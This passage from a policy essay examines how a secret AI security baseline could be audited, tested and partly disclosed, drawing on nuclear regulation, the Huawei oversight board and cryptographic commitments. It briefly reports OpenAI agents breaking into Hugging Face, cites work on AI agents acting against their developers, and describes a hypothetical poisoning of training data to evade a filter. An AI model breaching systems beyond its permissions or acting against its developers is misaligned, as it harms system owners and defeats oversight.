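Government testers would also try to break into the company's systems, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. A company that failed would first have to follow a plan to correct the problem, and would then face rising penalties, suspension of its operations and public disclosure that it had not complied.

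This approach would suit a classified standard, because the government can give its own inspectors and testers security clearances. Public disclosure of a fault would have to wait until the company had fixed it, as with weaknesses at nuclear plants. Suspension would be the hardest penalty to use, especially against a company whose models the military relies on, and companies would probably know that.

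Mitch and colleagues expect this regime to provide the most security and burden companies the most. In a second version, only developers that want to sell to the federal government would have to comply, and a third-party assessor would audit them. In a third, an industry consortium would certify its members and list them in a public registry. Private auditors would do much of the checking in the second and third versions, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

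### Private auditors

More than 40 researchers set out how such audits could work in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, including how well it protects its models from theft. The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels:

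- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about particular systems.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. The researchers want the leading companies to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 would let the auditor take still less on trust, but nobody can yet do it.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is also not yet feasible.

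If a company claims to have installed a device that slows down the copying of model weights, an auditor conducting the lowest level of audit might have to accept documents as proof. No audit now possible could rule out a determined lie. This is a serious limitation because a company that has skipped an expensive security measure has a reason to hide the omission.

The auditors would protect a company's secrets through measures such as signing strict nondisclosure agreements and reading some material only on the company's premises. To read a classified standard, they would also have to hold security clearances and have a need to know. Without those, they could check a company only against its own claims and policies, published regulations and good industry practice.

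An auditor whom the company pays may also hesitate to fail it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company in either direction. They propose standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. However, their proposals would also make it harder to do this work badly, which is some reassurance.

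Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. This would work well for a secret standard, because the public could see when a certificate expired without seeing the standard. A certificate could expire, for example, whenever the company moved its models to a new data centre.

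### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditing. On 3 December his AI task force met the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. CNA (2026) reported the commitments from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces a process for internal controls.
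- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Stopping a foreign spy from stealing a model's weights is a different problem.

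The timing is also awkward, because the auditor may start work a month before the company must have its standards in place. The companies will write those standards themselves, and CNA reported no requirement that they publish the auditor's findings.

| | RAND's government-enforced model | Brundage and colleagues' private audits | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government inspectors and testers | Independent private auditors | An external auditor, an internal team and a board committee |
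| Are they cleared? | The government could clear them | Only if the government agreed to clear them | No clearance among the reported commitments |
| Who pays? | Probably the government, unless Congress charged the companies | Usually the company, though the authors want alternatives | Presumably the company, which hires the auditor |
| Against which standard? | Requirements set under a new law | The company's claims and policies, regulations and industry practice | The accord and the company's internal standards |
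| What does the public see? | Which companies failed to comply | A summary or redacted report | The process for internal controls |

State audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, cannot give an auditor clearance to read a federal secret. A state can order a company to hire an auditor, and can decide who pays and what the company must publish. But if the federal government adopted a classified standard, an auditor working under state law would have to use a different one, and could pass a company that was violating the federal standard.

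### Certifying compliance with an unknown standard

Suppose the government solved these problems by giving the auditors security clearances, paying them itself and providing everything they asked for. If the auditors then announced that every AI company complied with the classified baseline, the public would know that the standard was enforced, but would have learned almost nothing about whether it was strong.

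Learning that a company passed a secret standard might give outsiders a reason to trust the standard less. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the standard is equally likely to be strong or weak. A company has a 60 percent chance of complying with a strong standard, which is difficult and expensive, and a 90 percent chance of complying with a weak one. Once the outsider learns that the company passed, the probability that the standard is strong falls from 50 percent to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.45), or 40 percent, because companies pass weak standards more often.

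The audit was still useful because it raised the chance that the company was following a strong standard from 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6) to 40 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a weak standard is easier to pass than a strong one. If every company passes at the first attempt, readers should be more suspicious of the standard than if a few had failed and then spent a year fixing their defences.

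Financial auditors avoid much of this difficulty because investors can read the accounting rules. When an auditor approves a company's accounts, a sceptic can look up how the rules treat a doubtful debt and argue that the rules are too generous. Outsiders could not make that argument about a classified baseline because they cannot read it.

The government could also ask the auditors whether the required measures would stop the attackers they are meant to stop. Auditors who visit every company might well notice that a compulsory measure does not work. But they would also need intelligence on how foreign states operate, and the training to use it. If the companies paid for the audits, they would have no reason to buy an opinion that the rules should be stricter.

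Testing can show more directly whether a standard is strong enough, if the testers can go beyond the attack it assumes. The NRC's mock attackers must stay within the design basis threat, so their defeats reveal little about whether that threat is demanding enough. The undercover testers at airports had more freedom, and they found weaknesses in equipment and procedures as well as careless screeners. If government hackers used a foreign intelligence service's methods and copied a dummy set of weights from a company that followed every rule, they would show that the baseline was too weak.

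If government agents tested a company's security by trying to steal from it, a failed attempt would show much less than a successful one, since real spies may have more skill and can keep trying for years. The agents might also never test the simplest method of theft, because few companies would let them offer engineers money.

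## What can be published about a secret standard, and what would it prove?

Officials have to decide how much of a security standard to publish. They would face the same decision about a test result if government hackers copied a dummy model from a company that followed every rule. Advocates of secrecy and of disclosure both say their policy makes a site safer, and each side is right about some parts of a standard.

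### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from a published threat level what they need to exceed. Suppose a gang knows that a plant's guards can defeat at most five, ten or fifteen attackers, but doesn't know which number is right. To be certain of winning, the gang has to recruit sixteen people. If the government publishes the figure and it is five, the gang needs only six. Keeping that figure secret makes the attack much harder at no cost to the plant.

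But if the figure is fifteen, the gang needs sixteen people whether or not it knows the figure, and publishing it might persuade the gang to give up. Secrecy therefore protects a weak standard more than a strong one. Outsiders can infer only a little from a government's silence, because governments also keep quiet to protect their intelligence sources.

The opposing argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern cryptographers follow this principle by publishing their methods, inviting outsiders to break them, and trusting the ones that survive. On this view, a defence that fails as soon as somebody reads about it was already weak, and secrecy only hid the weakness from people who might have fixed it.

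Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because users can change the key in seconds. Few of a building's secrets can be changed that easily. If a thief learns a password, the company can replace it the same day, but if he learns that armed guards need twelve minutes to reach the computers, the company may have to build a new guardhouse. Also, publishing a defence improves it only if capable people study it and somebody acts on what they find.

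Parts of an AI standard would pass Kerckhoffs's test. Good encryption protects stored weights even from a thief who knows which method the company used. A limit on how fast data can leave a computer still slows down someone who has read the limit, though he can plan around it. The number of guards on the night shift would fail the test, because knowing it would help an intruder plan a break-in.

### When disclosure helps the defenders

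Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to reconcile the two views. Peter Swire, an American law professor, asked how much publishing a fact would help attackers and, separately, how much it would help defenders. That gives four cases:

| | Attackers learn little | Attackers learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders gain a lot | Open source: publish, so that outsiders can find and fix flaws | Information sharing: there is a real trade-off, so tell the defenders who need to know |
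| Defenders gain little | Public domain: publishing makes little difference | Military: keep it secret |

A single standard for AI companies could contain all four kinds of information. Outside engineers could improve a published method of encrypting weights. A newly discovered flaw in software that every company uses belongs under information sharing, at least until the companies have fixed it. The position of a hidden sensor belongs in the military box. A general statement that spies want to steal models is already public.

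Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who charge a hidden trap may not get a second chance, but a hacker can easily test a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure, so secrecy about the firewall becomes less useful with each attempt. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), he used L in a working draft for the amount an attacker learns from each attack, and noted that secrecy helps a great deal with surveillance, where an intruder who trips an alarm may never find out what gave him away.

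Publishing detection methods can help attackers evade them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese operatives break into an AI company and work out how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with malicious text that the filter will not catch. If the company had published the filter's rules, the operatives would not have needed to break in. But if outsiders could easily test the filter, keeping its rules secret would only delay them.

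When Swire announced his paper on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected that Swire had treated computers too much like buildings. Aitel wrote that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. A thief who copies model weights also leaves the originals in place, so a company may not notice the theft and could go on relying on a secret that its attackers had learned months before.

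Swire concluded that disclosure tends to help only the attackers when a central authority knows who the defenders are and can order them to act. Disclosure does more good when there are many defenders and no way to reach them privately. A baseline for a handful of AI companies looks more like the first case, since the government could brief them. This is a reason to restrict the technical details, but it doesn't address whether the government wrote a good standard.

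Officials may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats disclosure's effects on security and on competition as largely independent questions. A security agency has a reputation and a budget to protect, even though it doesn't compete for customers. It could sincerely believe that a document is dangerous to publish and also be glad to keep it secret for these other reasons.

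### The public half of the nuclear standard

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rule, which appears in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, lists the kinds of attack and attacker that a nuclear plant must prepare for:

- Well-trained attackers, perhaps with military skills, who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to destroy.
- One group or several, coming through one entrance or more.
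- Help from an insider, who might join the fighting or only pass on information.
- Automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, and chemicals that incapacitate people.
- Vehicles on land or water, including vehicle bombs.
- A cyberattack.

The rule gives no numbers, and in 2007 it became less informative about weapons. The old wording covered weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones. The Commission shortened this to "including" to give itself more flexibility, so readers can no longer tell roughly where the list ends.

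Members of the public complained that this was secret rulemaking, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could change the details without telling anyone. The industry also objected and wanted the restricted documents made part of the rule so that plant owners would have a say in changes. The Commission replied that the public text contained everything plants were legally required to do. It said the restricted documents were only guidance and "not legally enforceable", and that adding them to the rule might have forced their release.

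This reply is legally coherent but not very reassuring. If the number of attackers appears only in guidance, no one can tell from the published rule alone how strong a defence the law requires. In practice, the Commission applies the restricted details when it reviews security plans and stages mock attacks.

The Commission also said that people could comment on the number of attackers without knowing the secret figure. Some did, arguing that plants should prepare for about 19, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The Commission disagreed, pointing out that official reports described the hijackers as four separate teams. Because the Commission's own figure was secret, the commenters never learned how far it was from 19.

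The public had a much better debate about aircraft, because the proposed rule openly excluded them. About 820 of the 919 comments asked for shields of steel beams and cables around plants, or something similar. The Commission refused, but it had to give reasons that people could judge. It argued that shooting down aircraft was the military's job and that plants had orders to limit the damage from a crash. Publishing what a standard leaves out may therefore help the public more than publishing another detail of what it includes.

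### The same split for an AI baseline

The following table illustrates how a government might divide a baseline for AI companies. No government has proposed it, and the requirements are invented.

| Part of the baseline | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop anyone from stealing or secretly altering the weights of covered models | Nothing |
| Attackers | State-backed hackers, who may have bribed an employee | The groups' names, tools and assumed budgets |
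| Attacks left out | A military assault, which the government handles | The government's plans for responding |
| Access | Companies limit who can reach the weights, and review the list every month | The names on the list and how the company checks them |
| Detection | Companies watch for attempts to copy the weights | The methods, and how much copying sets off an alarm |
| Inspections | Every site once a year, with an attempted break-in by government testers | Dates, scenarios and faults that the company has not yet fixed |
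| Revisions | The date of each change, and whether it made the rules stricter or looser | The wording of the restricted parts |
| Intelligence | Which agencies contributed, and whether any of them disagreed with the result | Their reports and sources |

A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from the published column. RAND has already described five classes of attacker and the measures that might stop them. Banerjee and Aarne openly discuss hostile states, insiders, terrorists and AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, along with defences such as access controls and logs that nobody can alter. A spy agency also knows its own abilities better than the people who wrote the standard do.

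The line on revisions goes further than the nuclear rule. If the government had to announce that it had loosened the baseline, Congress and reporters could ask why, even without seeing the text. The announcement might also encourage attackers, so officials could reasonably delay it for a few months. The line on attackers would probably cause more argument inside government. If the baseline were meant to stop criminals but not states, publishing that would embarrass whoever had approved it, but it is also what the public most needs to know.

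### The oversight board for Huawei

A published description shows what a standard is meant to do, but outsiders need someone's judgement to learn whether it works. Britain's arrangements for Huawei are the best example of officials regularly publishing such a judgement. Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest suppliers of telecoms equipment, and British phone networks used its products widely. In 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. About 40 staff there examine Huawei's products, including their confidential source code, for weaknesses. Huawei owns the centre, but the staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

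The government set up a board in 2014 to check that the centre was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists its members. The chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's electronic spying agency, GCHQ, and the deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The other members were two more Huawei managers, the director of the Banbury centre, several government officials, and security chiefs from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision. Each year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked whether headquarters was interfering with the centre.

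The board's published judgement became harsher as the centre found more problems. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance" that they had been, partly because Huawei could not reliably build the same software twice from the same source code. The centre's staff therefore couldn't be sure that the code they had examined matched the software running in British networks.

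In 2019 the board again gave only limited assurance. It said Huawei had made no material progress and that nothing it had seen gave it confidence in the company's plan to improve. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's commentary, called this the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security flaws that any national government had made. The board's assurance was still limited in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* praised Huawei for repairing individual faults but found "no overall improvement" in its engineering quality.

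Outsiders had good reasons to believe these reports. The board's members approved them unanimously, so Huawei's own executives had agreed to criticism of their company. Consensus may have softened the wording, but it makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely. The reports had no confidential annex, and the board said the published text was its full analysis, although the detailed product evaluations remained private.

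The grade of "limited assurance" about Huawei meant that the board doubted whether anyone could manage the risks in the long term, but it was easy to misread as a finding that British phone networks were insecure. The 2019 report explained that the grade was not a comment on the networks' current security and that they were no more vulnerable than the year before. An agency that graded an AI baseline would need to define its grades before it awarded any.

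The board could not tell phone companies what to buy. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027. The immediate cause was a change in American trade sanctions that May, which the National Cyber Security Centre feared would prevent it and the Banbury centre from providing enough assurance about some products. The years of critical reports may have made the decision easier to defend, but they did not cause it on their own.

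The reports stopped appearing after 2021. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributed the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* said that the department later responsible would not comment and that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the report. The board's terms of reference had left distribution to the National Security Adviser's discretion and, as with the American testing centre, nobody had a legal duty to keep publishing.

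The Huawei case also differs from an AI baseline because the board was criticising a foreign company's products, and the government had little reason to protect Huawei's reputation. The 2019 report was kinder about the government's own arrangements, calling them "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world". The auditors could not test that claim, because their instructions excluded the question of whether the arrangements were appropriate. An agency that graded its own standard for AI companies would be similarly tempted to be generous.

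### How a truthful summary can mislead

An average can hide the weakest site. Suppose inspectors visit 20 data centres, and 19 pass 98 percent of the checks while one passes 38 percent. The average is 95 percent, but a thief needs only the one bad site. A better summary would also give the lowest score and the number of sites below the pass mark, without naming them. Withholding names protects AI companies less than nuclear plants, because there are so few AI companies that an attacker could try them all. The agency might therefore have to wait to publish these figures until the bad site had fixed its faults.

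The choice of categories in a published figure also matters. Huawei's equipment in Britain contained an old operating system that had gone out of mainstream support. By the start of 2021, Huawei and the phone companies had fixed 52 percent of the affected circuit boards, another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining quarter still needed attention. An official could have combined the first two groups and announced that three-quarters of the problem was gone. Outsiders can tell the two groups apart because the HCSEC Oversight Board published the full breakdown.

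An agency can also publish its good results and withhold the bad ones, or publish everything too late to be useful. The public version of the National Academies' study of nuclear fuel came out nine months after the classified one. When the agency under review controls the redactions, as TSA did with the airport audits, readers cannot tell whether it removed information to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

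Congress could reduce some of these problems by setting the contents and date of the summary in advance. If the law required the same ten figures every March, a missing figure would be obvious. A reviewer who had read the classified version could also state publicly whether the summary was fair, without revealing what was classified. The reviewer would need to be independent of the agency.

### A legal duty to review secret decisions

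Surveillance law offers a model for making officials publish what they safely can. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government requests to spy, usually in secret and without anyone to argue the other side. Some of its rulings interpret public statutes, so for years the government could follow interpretations the public had never seen.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to review for release any Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The government must publish as much of the opinion as practicable, but may black out passages. If officials decide that national security requires withholding the whole opinion, they must still publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation.

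A law creating an AI baseline could impose a similar duty. Each time the agency changed the class of attacker or dropped a required measure, officials would have to review the decision and publish either an edited version or a summary. They would have to do this even if no outsider filed a freedom-of-information request. Such a duty would have applied when the nuclear commissioners removed two weapons from the assumed attack.

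One weakness of the duty is that executive officials decide what to black out and may take a narrow view of what counts as significant. The model also suits legal reasoning better than engineering. A judge's explanation of a statute often still makes sense when the target's name is removed, but a rule about detecting intruders may not if the detection method is blacked out.

### Proving that nobody has changed the text

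An official who shows a secret standard to a new inspector general could hand over an altered copy. A cryptographic commitment to the original, published beforehand, would reveal the change without letting the public read the standard. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using commitments to hold computerised decisions to account.

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same text gets the same string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a string of 64 characters that starts with d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added at the end, the string starts with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string.

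Suppose an agency finishes its AI baseline on 1 March 2027, and the text allows twenty employees near the weights.

1. The agency adds a long random number to the end of the file, calculates the hash and publishes it. The file and the number stay in a safe.
2. In 2028 the companies complain, and officials quietly change twenty to three hundred.
3. In 2029 a cleared inspector general asks for the 2027 text. An official gives her the altered version and says that it never changed.
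4. She calculates the hash of that file, with the random number, and it does not match the one published in 2027. She now knows that this is not the original.

She can announce the mismatch without revealing any of the standard, and she could have announced a match just as safely. Company engineers could make the same check on their own copies, which would show whether every company had received the same rules.

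The random number prevents guessing. If the agency published only the hash of "The site must defeat 12 attackers", anyone could hash that sentence with every number from 1 to 100 and see which hash matched. A 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

The inspector general still could not recover the original text from its hash. If officials had destroyed the file, she would know it was missing but not what it said, so a second body such as the National Archives should keep a sealed copy. The agency would also have to publish a new hash for every revision. The public could then count the revisions, but could not tell from the hashes whether a change fixed a spelling mistake or removed a defence.

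A commitment proves nothing about whether the standard is adequate. A baseline that required only a single padlock and one that could stop the world's best spies would each produce 64 random-looking characters, and both would pass the inspector general's check.
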